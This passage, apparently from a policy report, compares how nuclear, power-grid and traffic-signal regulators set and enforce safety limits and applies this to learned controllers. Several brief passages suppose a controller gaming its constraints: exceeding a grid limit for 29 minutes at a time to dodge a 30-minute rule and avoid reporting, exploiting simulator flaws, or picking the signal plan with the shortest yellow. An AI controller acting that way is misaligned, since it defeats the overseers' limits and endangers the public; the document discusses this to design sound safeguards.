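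The margin also depends on maintenance. If technicians calibrated the electronics half as often and the drift doubled to 6 points, the combined error would be about 7.2 points and the highest safe setting would fall to 110.8%. The surveillance requirements have to specify how often to calibrate, because the calculation is wrong if technicians calibrate late. A setting can also be too low, since at 102% harmless fluctuations around full power could shut down the reactor.

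A trip is a run-time monitor that works the same way whether a person, a conventional control system or a neural network is running the reactor. But if the trip were the only limit, a reward for producing electricity would encourage a learned controller to run the reactor at 112%. A reactor's licence prevents this by also setting a maximum power for normal operation.

### Generic Letter 88-16

Operators replace part of a reactor's fuel every year or two, and each new mixture of fresh and used fuel behaves a little differently. The mixture affects several limits, such as how far the control rods may extend into the core and how much heat each length of fuel may produce. These values used to be in the technical specifications, so the operator generally needed a licence amendment for each load of fuel.

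The NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (Generic Letter 88-16, 1988) told all reactor operators that processing changes to these limits was "an unnecessary burden" on them and on NRC staff. The staff mostly just confirmed that an operator had used an approved method and that the new values were consistent with the safety analysis. The Oconee plant, supported by a group of owners of similar reactors, had proposed removing the values from the technical specifications, and the NRC encouraged other operators to do the same.

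An operator who wanted to switch applied for an amendment that made three changes to the specifications:

1. It defined a new document, the Core Operating Limits Report, to hold the values for the current load of fuel.
2. It required the operator to calculate those values with named, NRC-approved methods and to send the report to the NRC.
3. It replaced the values in the specifications with references to the report.

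The table shows what changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to stay within the limits | In the licence | In the licence |
| Method of calculation | Approved by the NRC | Approved by the NRC and named in the licence |
| Criteria the results must meet | Limits in the safety analysis | Limits in the safety analysis |
| Values for each load of fuel | In the licence | In the operator's report |
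| NRC review of new values | Before the plant uses them | Not required beforehand |

The NRC still received every report as soon as the operator issued it, along with any revisions made between refuellings. Copies went to its regional office and to the inspector stationed at the plant. NRC staff could therefore follow how the values changed, even though they no longer approved them.

An application for the River Bend plant in Louisiana shows how a limit the operator calculates can depend on one that only the NRC can change. Gulf States Utilities (1989) asked to move several limits from the plant's specifications to a report, including the operating limit on the critical power ratio. This ratio is the power at which part of a fuel assembly would begin to boil dry, divided by the assembly's actual power, so a higher ratio is safer. The safety limit in normal operation was 1.07, and it stayed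 in the specifications, where the company could not change it on its own. The operating limit was 1.07 plus the largest drop in the ratio from any analysed disturbance. If the worst disturbance lowered the ratio by 0.18 (an invented figure), the operating limit would be 1.25. If new fuel increased the drop to 0.22, the company would have to raise the operating limit to 1.29, and could do so without an amendment.

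Gulf States Utilities also expected the change to make its calculations more accurate, because it could plan the next load of fuel about six months later than before, when it would know more about how the current load had performed. The company also wanted to move some trip settings, so the arrangement covered more than the limits that operators use from day to day.

### Maine Yankee and the misuse of an approved method

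Under Generic Letter 88-16, safety depends on operators using the approved methods correctly. An operator that wanted to run an approved computer code itself, instead of hiring the fuel supplier, first had to send the NRC a detailed report showing that its staff could do so. In October 1995, the NRC proposed dropping this requirement for operators that followed a set of guidelines, but then decided against it. According to the NRC's *Issue 183*, staff concluded that less oversight "was not justified" because operators might misapply approved methods and because cores with a mixture of fuel designs had made the analysis more complex.

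The staff had a recent example in Maine Yankee, a plant whose licensed power the NRC had raised in 1978 and again in 1989. According to an order in the Federal Register (1996), the NRC received anonymous allegations in December 1995, the central one being that managers at the company responsible for the safety analysis knew the emergency cooling did not meet the requirements at the higher power levels and had misrepresented this to the NRC.

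The NRC's *Report of the Maine Yankee Lessons Learned Task Group* (1996) confirms that the plant's operator had not met the conditions the NRC set when it approved the operator's computer code for analysing small leaks of coolant. The NRC's inspector general found that staff did not follow up after approving the code in January 1989, and did not know until December 1995 that the plant was failing to meet five of the conditions. In January 1996, the NRC limited the reactor to its original 2,440 megawatts of heat, about 10% below the 2,700 it had most recently allowed. An NRC team later found adequate safety margins at 2,440 megawatts, but the operator had not shown that the plant could run safely at 2,700. The NRC's chairman named pressure to contain costs as one root cause of the plant's problems.

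The misuse therefore went unnoticed for almost seven years, until someone reported it anonymously. A Core Operating Limits Report might not have revealed it, because a list of values does not show whether the operator met the conditions attached to the method. The case shows that approving a method achieves little if nobody checks how the operator uses it, though a single case is not enough to estimate how often operators misapply approved methods.

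The NRC reversed the decision recorded in *Issue 183* and dropped the requirement in June 1999. *Proposed NRC Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1* (Travers, 1999), a memo from the agency's executive director for operations, gives three reasons. The guidelines required operators to obey every condition attached to a method, NRC inspectors would oversee the new arrangement, and the arrangement did not apply to codes for loss-of-coolant accidents, such as the code used at Maine Yankee. The first reason is not very reassuring, since Maine Yankee was already supposed to obey the conditions. The inspections and the exclusion of the most critical codes are more reassuring.

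The guidelines that the NRC (1999) issued require an operator to:

- use only methods that the NRC has already accepted, and not new or altered ones
- write procedures that include each method's restrictions
- have the method's developer, or someone already qualified, train the people who will use it
- compare its own results with known ones, such as measurements from the reactor's start-up tests, and explain any large differences
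- keep quality records, consider the developer's updates and tell the developer about errors.

The operator tells the NRC at least three months before first using a method in this way, and keeps its records ready for an audit. This is a management-based rule for the people who do the calculations. The NRC had found that errors in safety analyses came more often from a code's users than from the code itself.

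### Applying this to a retrained controller

A regulator that had to approve every new version of a learned controller would face the same problem the NRC faced before 1988. The problem would probably be worse, because learned controllers can change often. The cooling controllers that Luo and colleagues tested retrained every day. The regulator could instead fix the legal limit, approve a method for calculating the constraint threshold, and let the developer and operator recalculate the threshold after each retraining.

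In the invented chemical store, the approved method might set the threshold at the legal limit of 30 °C minus the sensor error and the largest overshoot in a fixed set of tests. With a sensor error of 0.5 °C and an overshoot of 1.5 °C, the threshold would be 28 °C. If a retrained controller overshot by 2.5 °C, the threshold would fall to 27 °C. An inspector could check the subtraction in a minute and spend the rest of the visit examining the tests.

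The limit is harder to calculate for a reinforcement learning controller than for a reactor, whose fuel stays the same when the operator changes a number in the Core Operating Limits Report. Changing a controller's threshold may mean retraining the controller, and the new policy may overshoot by a different amount. The developer would have to repeat the tests on the exact version that will run in the plant.

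Engineers can also compare reactor calculations with measurements from the core and with decades of earlier results. They have no equally well-established way to calculate what a neural network will do in untested conditions. The approved method would therefore have to consist largely of tests, with a run-time monitor in case the tests missed something. The tests should not rely on the training simulator alone, because the controller may have learned to exploit the simulator's flaws.

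Based on the nuclear guidelines and the Maine Yankee case, an approved method for a learned controller would need at least:

1. **Conditions of use.** The method should name the plant, its equipment and the range of conditions it covers. The NRC warns that combining one supplier's code with another's may not give cautious results. A new pump from a different maker could similarly invalidate a controller's tests.
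2. **A list of permitted changes.** Developers might be free to change the network's weights and the threshold, but not the reward, the definition of a cost, the sensors or the tests.
3. **A formula for the margin.** It should specify how to combine sensor error, delay and overshoot.
4. **Tests with pass marks.** These should include rare faults, and the developer should check the simulator against the plant's own records.
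5. **A fallback.** The plant should return to an earlier version or a conventional controller if a new version fails a test or conditions leave the approved range.
6. **A report on each version.** It should give the threshold and the test results, so that the regulator can see a margin shrinking over several versions.

The list of permitted changes would be the hardest part to write. In comments that Travers attached to the memo, the software firm Studsvik asked which updates to a code were significant enough to need NRC review. Staff replied that this was "too complex a topic to fully address in a generic manner". The question is even harder for neural networks, because retraining can alter every weight without changing behaviour much, and a small change in the weights can sometimes change behaviour a lot. US regulators of medical software face a similar problem and can approve a plan for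 changes in advance.

The frequency of retraining also affects how well a regulator can check a controller. An inspector can read one report per load of fuel, but is unlikely to read the 365 a year that daily retraining would produce. A controller that learns continuously never has a finished version to test. A regulator could reasonably require the developer to train new versions away from the plant and install one every few months, after it has passed the tests.

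### How nuclear regulators treat AI

The NRC began reviewing its rules for AI in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. The review covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 guides, and the NRC reports that it found them "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clearer guidance. The NRC's website now calls AI "super intelligence", which, according to its page *Super Intelligence*, is only a change of name following an executive order of September 2026.

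Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight categories of possible gap:

- manual actions that the guides take for granted
- special computations
- tests before and during a plant's start-up that may leave out AI
- requirements for habitable conditions when a plant runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
- software for critical applications
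- support for radiation safety
- a miscellaneous group that includes training and human factors.

The categories on computations and periodic testing are the most relevant to thresholds, because a regulator would have to decide whether an operator may use AI to calculate a limit and how often to retest a controller that learns. The review identified possible gaps in 71 guides and recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and the testing of computations. It found that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

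An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred various kinds of guidance and put new regulations among its least favoured options. This preference is understandable while nuclear plants make limited use of AI, but Dennis also notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers cannot easily tell whether an application is complete.

In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which gives principles for keeping nuclear facilities safe and secure when they use AI. These principles can help a developer plan a system, but an inspector needs something more specific to decide whether a particular threshold is acceptable.

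In an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for software that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. The participants insisted that the plant would still need several different barriers against an accident. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and setting tight boundaries to keep the software within the conditions it was trained on. They concluded that being able to explain the AI's output would not be enough for high-stakes uses.

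Their caution seems right. A plant that uses better monitoring to run closer to its limits gives up some of the margin that would protect it against faults the monitoring missed. Nobody ran the software in a working reactor as part of the exercise, so the exercise provides informed opinion about these safeguards but no evidence of how well they would work.

### The 2026 rewrite of the reactor rules

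A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The changes so far have mostly been to rules other than 50.36, which the NRC last amended in December 2024. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC proposed a further overhaul in September. Its summary of the proposed changes, reproduced in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), includes more flexibility in licensing control-room staff but does not mention technical specifications or AI.

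A July 2026 proposal could affect how operators calculate limits. Operators now often need a licence amendment to replace an analysis method described in their safety report, even when the new method is better. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would let them make some of these changes without prior approval if they used an NRC-approved programme for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. In 1988 the NRC stopped approving each value and relied on its approval of the method. Under the proposal, it would in some cases rely instead on its approval of the operator's process for testing methods.

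This would suit learned controllers, whose developers change their methods often. But it would make a repeat of Maine Yankee harder to detect, because an inspector could no longer just compare the operator's work with a fixed list of conditions. The NRC would need enough staff able to judge whether an operator's tests of a new model were adequate.

The same proposal would let applicants suggest alternatives to fixed numerical criteria, such as limits on temperature or pressure. In a separate proposal, the NRC would remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely more on explicit dose limits. Its officials said the duty had led to excessive caution at very low doses, and the existing dose limits would remain. A learned controller constrained only by a dose limit would have no incentive to keep doses well below it, as with turbidity at Drayton Valley.

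Another proposal, Part 57, covers very small reactors and addresses autonomous control. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) says the executive order required a final rule by 23 November 2026. An NRC summary says applicants could include features that let a reactor run autonomously or be controlled from another site. Power Magazine adds that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. An autonomous reactor would not have to use a learned controller, since conventional automation could also run a simple plant.

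In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general objects that Part 57 would give the NRC's central job to industry by letting each applicant choose its own definitions, quality programme and design standard. Generic Letter 88-16 gave operators much less freedom, because the NRC still approved the methods and the results had to satisfy the existing safety analysis. If a company could also choose the criteria for judging its results, an approved method would provide much less protection.

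In support of Part 57, the NRC argues that requirements should match the hazard, and it expects very small reactors to be less dangerous than large ones. Power Magazine reports that reviewers could concentrate on the worst accident imaginable instead of working through many lesser ones. If even that accident would do little harm beyond the site, the NRC can reasonably leave more of the limits to the operator. It would have to check the estimate of that accident very carefully, because the decision would depend on it.

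## Power grids, where limits are divided between equipment owners and grid operators

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity between regions. Its lines and transformers belong to many companies, whereas a nuclear plant has one operator. When a line fails, its power immediately shifts to other lines, perhaps in another company's territory. If those lines overload and switch off too, the failure can cascade. In August 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Three of the first big lines to fail had sagged into overgrown trees while carrying less current than their emergency ratings allowed.

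The grid standards were voluntary until Congress made them mandatory in 2005. They now divide the job of setting limits between equipment owners and grid operators.

### Who writes and enforces the standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, develops the standards and enforces them with regional bodies. In the United States, the standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, as FERC explained when it approved an early set of standards on grid limits.

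Companies in the industry vote on each draft standard, and more than 80% of first ballots fail, according to NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026). NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2021-08 Modifications to FAC-008-5* (2023) reports that NERC received a request in July 2021 to revise its standard on equipment ratings, partly to clarify what "jointly owned" means. Five years later, NERC was planning to resubmit the project under a new procedure that it expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. FERC can speed up the process by setting a deadline. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) reports that in July FERC gave NERC until the end of the year to produce standards for large computing facilities that connect to the grid.

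This process is too slow to keep thousands of line limits up to date, so the standards contain few numbers. They mostly assign responsibility for choosing each number and require whoever chooses it to follow a written method.

### How a rating becomes a system limit

The numbers pass through several hands:

1. **The owner rates its equipment.** Under the standard FAC-008-5, the owner of a line or transformer documents a method and uses it to calculate a normal rating, which the equipment can carry continuously, and an emergency rating, which it can carry for a limited time. The weakest component decides. If a line's conductor can carry 1,200 amps but a switch at one end can carry only 1,000, the rating is 1,000.
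2. **The reliability coordinator writes the method for system limits.** This organisation oversees the grid across a wide area. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011-4) requires its method to cover voltage, stability and the equipment failures that the grid must be able to survive. It also has to explain which of the owners' ratings to use, so that everyone works with the same ones.
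3. **The transmission operator sets the limits for its own area.** It runs a smaller part of the grid and must follow the coordinator's method, under NERC's *Establish and Communicate System Operating Limits* (FAC-014-3). It then sends the limits to the coordinator.
4. **The coordinator sets the limits that matter most to its neighbours.** These include stability limits that affect more than one transmission operator. They also include Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits (IROLs), which guard against instability and cascading failures.
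5. **The transmission operator keeps the grid within the limits.** NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires it to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to act on any exceedance. If two organisations have different values for a limit, it must use the stricter one.

ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by a regional body, explains that the FAC standards cover what a limit is and the operating standards cover how to run the grid within it. FAC-011-4 and FAC-014-3 took effect on 1 April 2024. Coyne's August 2026 list of standards due to take effect included no replacement for FAC-008, FAC-014 or TOP-001, though the industry had just been voting on a new version of FAC-011.

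Limits are divided this way because each organisation has information the other lacks. An equipment owner knows the age of its transformers but cannot tell how much power will reach them if a line fails two states away. The grid operator can calculate that but has never inspected the transformers.

### Limits on what would happen next

An exceedance can occur while every line is within its rating. Suppose two identical lines supply a city, each with a normal rating of 800 megawatts and an emergency rating of 1,000, and each is carrying 600. If one failed, the other would have to carry all 1,200 megawatts, which is more than its emergency rating. Under FAC-011-4 this is already an exceedance, so the operator has to reduce the total to 1,000 megawatts, or 500 on each line.

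A learned controller given only the present flows and a limit of 800 would detect no problem. It would also need a prediction of the flows after each possible failure, which means 2,000 predictions before every action on a grid with 2,000 lines, transformers and generators.

The coordinator's method also has to treat manually cutting off customers as a last resort. When planning for a failure, operators may count on it only after they have used every other available adjustment. Without that rule, a controller might learn to cut off customers as a quick way to relieve an overloaded line.

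Grids also have automatic schemes that disconnect customers when voltage or frequency falls too low. Under FAC-011-4, coordinators may not count on these schemes when they set stability limits. It would make sense to apply the same rule to developers who set constraint thresholds for a controller with a run-time monitor. If a developer loosened a threshold because they expected the monitor to catch any mistake, the plant would appear to have two layers of protection but would really have only one.

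### Thirty minutes to correct an exceedance

Each IROL has a maximum time, called Tv, that the grid may stay outside it. The coordinator's method includes the criteria for choosing Tv, but the definition quoted in FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) caps it at 30 minutes. TOP-001-6 forbids a transmission operator from staying outside an IROL continuously for longer than Tv.

None of the usual forms of constraint in reinforcement learning can express this rule. A limit on every step is too strict, because it would forbid even a one-minute exceedance after a lightning strike. A daily cap of 30 minutes in total would forbid two separate 20-minute exceedances, which the rule allows. The developer would have to add a clock to the controller's state that starts when the grid passes the limit and resets when the grid returns within it.

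An optimiser could exploit such a clock by exceeding the limit for 29 minutes, returning within it for one minute and starting again. The grid would be outside the limit for almost 97% of the day, yet each exceedance would be short enough to satisfy the wording of TOP-001-6. FERC had closed this gap years earlier by accepting the definition on the understanding that operators may exceed an IROL only after a failure on the grid, while they are working to correct it. FERC records that NERC agreed. Human operators probably understand this without being told, but a developer would have to write it into the controller's constraints.

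Reporting rules leave a similar gap. The transmission operator must always report the most serious exceedances to the coordinator, including any that involve an IROL or a line already above its rating. The coordinator's method can exempt cases where a line would exceed its rating only after another failure, provided the operator resolves the problem within 30 minutes. If a controller repeatedly ran the grid in that condition for 25 minutes at a time, the coordinator might never receive a report, and an auditor would need the transmission operator's logs to discover the pattern.

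### How well owners' ratings hold up

All of these limits depend on the owners' ratings, which in turn depend on the accuracy of the owners' records. Current heats a line and the metal expands, so the line hangs lower. Its rating therefore depends partly on how far it can sag before it comes too close to the ground or a tree. If the ground is two metres higher than on the drawings, the rating is too high even if the engineer calculated it correctly.

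In October 2010, NERC asked owners across North America to check whether their lines matched their designs in the field, starting with the most important lines. Many used aircraft with laser scanners. They found lines that hung closer to the ground than their designs allowed, and had to raise them, remove obstacles or lower the ratings. Although the owners were checking their own equipment, laser measurements are much better evidence than another review of the paperwork.

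Wrong ratings have continued to turn up. FAC-008-5 requires ratings to agree with the owner's method, and TRC Companies' *Facility Ratings Compliance Through a Corporate Community Approach* calls this one of the requirements that companies break most often. Usually the ratings database doesn't match the equipment on the grid. For example, a crew might replace a damaged switch with a smaller one after a storm, and nobody updates the database. TRC sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to stress the problem. A count of violations also doesn't show how many lines were ever in danger of overloading.

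US law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. TRC Companies describes one case in which FERC staff alleged that a utility's ratings were inconsistent with its own rating method. In 2021, FERC proposed fining PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, $42 million over its line clearances, though the case later settled for much less.

An owner can have reasons to rate a line too high or too low. A high rating postpones the cost of a stronger line. A low rating protects the equipment, but other people pay for the lost capacity because the line may no longer be able to carry as much power from cheap generators. That is a good reason to let someone else inspect the method and the equipment, even if the owner is still the best person to calculate the rating.

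On many grids, conventional market software already chooses the cheapest combination of generators every few minutes and regularly loads lines up to their limits, which uses up any slack in the ratings. A learned controller that did the same would inherit an existing problem with the ratings.

### Ratings that follow the weather

Owners have traditionally given a line one rating for summer and another for winter, based on cautious assumptions about the weather. FERC's Order 881, issued in December 2021, requires ratings used over the next ten days to reflect air temperature. These ratings must be recalculated hourly from up-to-date forecasts, change with every 5°F or less, and account for the lack of sunshine at night.

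IEEE 738, the engineering standard that many owners use for this calculation, treats the line as a balance of heat. The highest safe current, I, is the one at which the line loses heat as fast as it gains it:

I = √((c + r − s) / R)

Here c is the heat carried off by the air, r is the heat the line radiates and s is the heat it absorbs from the sun, all in watts per metre. R is the electrical resistance of one metre of line. The standard gives an example for a common type of conductor that may reach 100°C, with the air at 40°C and a light wind of 0.61 metres per second. The values are c = 81.9, r = 39.1, s = 22.4 and R = 0.0000939 ohms, which gives a rating of about 1,025 amps.

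Repeating the calculation at other air temperatures, with the same wind and sun, gives approximately these ratings:

| Air temperature | Rating (amps) | Difference from 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| 45°C | 975 | −5% |
| 40°C | 1,025 | |
| 30°C | 1,115 | +9% |
| 20°C | 1,200 | +17% |
| 0°C | 1,345 | +31% |

An owner that kept the limit at 1,025 amps all summer would waste capacity on most days. On a 45°C day, it would allow 50 amps too many when people were running their air conditioners. Adjusting the rating for temperature can therefore make the grid cheaper and safer. But it also removes the margin that protected the line on cool days, so an error in the line's recorded height matters on more days of the year.

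The owner still makes the decisions that involve judgement, such as the highest temperature the metal may reach and how little wind to assume. The rating then changes with the weather forecast, without anyone making a new decision. FERC doesn't approve each owner's formula in advance, unlike the nuclear regulator, which does approve methods for setting reactor limits. But owners must share their ratings and methods with the transmission provider and, in regional markets, with an independent market monitor.

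An outsider with the method and the temperature record can recalculate the limit for any past hour. An inspector of Luo and colleagues' cooling controllers, which retrained every day, would need a saved copy of that day's neural networks to do the same. A developer who wants an adaptive threshold should, where possible, calculate it from measured quantities with a fixed formula.

The compliance date for Order 881 was 12 July 2025. Texas RE's *Facility Ratings Documentation and Workbooks* (2025) notes that the order does not apply in its region, which covers most of Texas. Several regional grid operators asked for more time because their software was not ready, and some were still working towards later dates in 2026.

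Dynamic line ratings also account for conditions such as wind and cloud. In the IEEE example, doubling the wind speed at 40°C raises the rating to about 1,190 amps, almost as much as cooling the air by 20 degrees. In June 2024, FERC issued an advance notice, an early and nonbinding step, asking for comments on whether to require ratings that reflect sunshine on all lines and wind on some congested ones. For dynamic ratings, Order 881 requires only that regional market operators be able to accept them from owners who choose to use them. Wind is harder to use than temperature because it varies along a line, and a stretch sheltered by a hill can overheat while a sensor on the ridge records a strong breeze.

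### Reinforcement learning outside the simulator

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers rarely train or test these methods on real equipment. The exceptions are mostly low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings. Work on the grid itself relies mainly on simulators because a mistake on a real grid could be serious.

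At least one reinforcement learning controller has been installed in a transmission control centre. Engineers in Jiangsu, China, connected it to the grid's management software, and the two exchanged data every five minutes. The controller had learned to regulate voltage and reduce energy losses without overloading lines. Its published tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they are better evidence than tests on an invented network, but they provide little evidence of how the controller would perform over years of storms and equipment failures.

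Grid operators more often use other kinds of machine learning to help their staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that improves forecasts and gives staff recommendations in real time. A person remains responsible for the decision, but may have little time to question a recommendation if they must act within two minutes.

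The research also shows how developers end up choosing limits. Most limits on a grid have to hold at every moment, according to Su and colleagues, but some training methods only encourage a controller to respect them. One study they cite measured how far each voltage went beyond 5% above or below its standard value, then added up these amounts across the network. One location that was 9% too high would add 4 points to the total, the same as 40 locations that were each 5.1% too high. The 9% deviation could damage equipment, even though the 40 small ones might be harmless. NERC's standards require the transmission operator to set voltage limits by the coordinator's method, and each location normally needs its own. A developer who constrained only the total would in effect replace those limits with a different one.

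With adaptive ratings, a controller trained with one fixed rating for a line would be out of date within the hour. It needs either the current rating as an input or a separate check on each proposed action, like the one in the cooling plants. The separate check seems safer because conventional software can already calculate how power flows would change if a line failed.

These checks would also have to be more frequent. TOP-001-6 requires a full assessment only every 30 minutes, but a controller that acts every five minutes could change the grid six times in that period. An operator using such a controller should check the effects of possible failures before each action.

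### Who is responsible for a learned controller's limits

NERC's standards impose duties on organisations that own, plan or run the grid, including transmission operators and reliability coordinators, but not on firms that only develop control software. If a developer's controller overloaded a line, the transmission operator would be responsible for the exceedance and could recover its losses from the developer only under their contract. The operator therefore has a strong reason to keep control of the thresholds and to insist on seeing the developer's test results before connecting the controller.

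More specific rules may follow, since NERC names AI tools, along with cloud computing and large computing facilities, as a main focus of its work over the next three years. But none of the nine projects it plans to finish before its new procedure starts is about AI that controls the grid, so the general duties apply for now.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that models of a physical process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed, and they expect owners and operators to manage both risks.

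NERC's standards allocate responsibility the same way, but the guidance is advisory and carries no fines. It also assumes that operators can detect drift. A transmission operator could do so by comparing its controller's predicted flows with metered flows, and could widen the margin the same day if the errors grew. It would probably need the developer to correct the model itself.

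## Traffic signals, where standards fix minimum timings and a separate device enforces them

Two adaptive systems, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Sydney, have run traffic signals on public streets for more than forty years, under standards that fix some timings and let the systems adjust others. Engineers wrote the rules these systems follow, but a learned controller would need much the same limits.

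In the United States, most of those limits come from the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes. The U.S. Department of Transportation calls it the national standard for all public roads. The current version is FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD with Revision 1* (2025).

### What an adaptive signal may change

The simplest signals repeat fixed timings all day. An actuated signal has detectors that let it extend a green while cars keep arriving, or skip a direction's green when nobody is waiting. SCOOT and SCATS also coordinate groups of junctions. They adjust how much green each direction gets, how long a full cycle lasts, and the delay between one junction turning green and the next, so that a line of cars can pass through several in a row.

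Software can change the type of turn a signal allows. The manual lets the rules for right turns change "as traffic conditions change", according to Wisconsin DOT, which publishes a state edition. Drivers might have to give way to pedestrians at quiet times and get a green arrow at busy times. But whenever the arrow is green, any pedestrian signal on the crosswalk those drivers turn across must show a steady "don't walk".

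The software may not shorten a yellow light in response to heavy traffic. The manual's 2009 edition, quoted in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014), requires the yellow to stay the same within a signal plan, which is a stored set of timings for a period such as the morning rush. Different plans for the same junction may have different yellows, so a controller that chose between plans could learn to choose the one with the shortest yellow. A city would therefore need to check the yellow in every plan the controller can select.

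### How long a yellow light lasts

The manual has long recommended a yellow light of 3 to 6 seconds. Engineers can depart from this guidance for a good reason, but some states have made it stricter. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 47.36.022 Traffic control signals* (2012) makes the manual's minimum binding at every signal in the state.

Within the range, engineers calculate the yellow from the speed of the traffic. The Code of Maryland Regulations' *Minimum Yellow Change Intervals* gives the usual formula and makes the result a legal minimum wherever the state's traffic control monitoring systems are in use:

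Y = 1.0 + 0.733S / (D + 0.32G)

Y is the yellow time in seconds, S is the approach speed in miles per hour, D is the braking rate in feet per second squared, and G is the slope in percent. The 1.0 is the driver's reaction time in seconds. At 45 mph on a level road, with braking of 10 ft/s², the yellow lasts 1 + 33/10 = 4.3 seconds. On a 5% downhill slope, it lasts 4.9 seconds.

The formula protects a driver who is just too close to stop. A car at 45 mph travels 66 feet per second. It needs 284 feet to stop, 66 while the driver reacts and 218 while braking. A driver any closer than that has to keep going and takes up to 4.3 seconds to reach the stop line.

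With a 3-second yellow, the same car could cover only 198 feet before the light turned red. A driver between 198 and 284 feet away could neither stop in time nor reach the line before red. The manual's minimum is therefore too short for this road, even though it is within the recommended range.

The length of the yellow also depends on which inputs an agency chooses. Maryland's highway agency adds 5 mph to the posted speed, according to a table in the Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval*. Florida's transport department uses the posted speed but assumes that drivers take 1.4 seconds to react, and it sets a minimum yellow of 3.4 seconds.

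| Inputs for a level road with a 45 mph limit | Speed used | Reaction time | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted speed, standard reaction time | 45 mph | 1.0 s | 4.3 s |
| Maryland's highway agency | 50 mph | 1.0 s | 4.7 s, which the agency sets at 5 s |
| Florida | 45 mph | 1.4 s | 4.7 s before rounding up |

Maryland and Florida have both added a margin to their yellow times, Maryland for drivers who speed and Florida for drivers who react slowly. These margins are tenths of a second, but they deserve some care because FHWA associates well-timed yellows with 36–50% less red-light running.

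If a developer gave a learned controller only the 3-to-6-second range for yellow lights and rewarded it for moving cars, it might set a 3-second yellow on a 45 mph road. A traffic engineer should calculate the yellow time for each approach and store it where the learned software cannot change it.

### How long pedestrians get to cross

A pedestrian signal shows a walking figure when people may start crossing, then a flashing hand to give those already in the road time to finish, then a steady hand. The manual's chapter *Pedestrian Control Features* recommends at least 7 seconds for the walking figure, but permits as little as 4 where few people cross.

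The pedestrian clearance time should be long enough for someone who steps off the kerb just as the walking figure ends to cross at 3.5 feet per second. A 60-foot road therefore needs about 17 seconds. The steady hand must show for at least 2 seconds before any conflicting traffic gets a green, and those seconds can be part of the clearance time or follow it. The 2009 edition of the FHWA's manual required 3 seconds.

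A second calculation covers slower walkers. The walking figure and clearance time together should last long enough for someone who starts 6 feet behind the kerb to cross at 3 feet per second, which takes 66/3 = 22 seconds on the same road. Showing the walking figure for 7 seconds, followed by 17 seconds of clearance, is enough. If the figure is shown for only the shortest permitted time, the total is about 21 seconds, so the engineer would have to extend that time to about 5 seconds.

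These times limit adaptive control more than the yellow does. Two cars on a side street might need only 6 seconds of green, but if a pedestrian has pressed the button to cross the main road, the main road has to stay red for about 24 seconds.

The manual does let a detector that tracks people in the road adjust one timing, the pedestrian clearance time, to their actual walking speed. This could help someone who needs 25 seconds to cross, but if the detector lost sight of them, it could cut their time short. A cautious city would let the detector add to the 17 seconds but never subtract from them.

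### The malfunction management unit

The box beside a junction contains the controller, which selects the signals, and a separate device that checks what the lights actually show. The manual's chapter *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* requires this device and calls it a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. Cities were using these run-time monitors long before anyone considered learned signal control.

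*NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit* describes one model of monitor, which measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the green, yellow, red and walk lights. It checks for greens, yellows or walk signals that would send people into each other's path, and can also detect a set of lights that has gone dark or is showing two colours at once. Because the unit measures the electricity going to the lamps, it can catch wiring faults as well as software mistakes.

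The device must distinguish a real fault from a brief flicker. EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* (2017), for the same model, specifies that a conflict counts as a fault if it lasts longer than 450 milliseconds, but not if it lasts less than 200. The unit typically responds after 350 milliseconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 30 feet in 450 milliseconds.

These figures are for a monitor built to TS 1, an older standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade body. NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021) sets out the successor standard, TS 2. NEMA (1989) describes the definitions in TS 1 as the consensus of the equipment industry. So although the federal regulator requires the monitor, manufacturers have a large part in writing its technical specifications.

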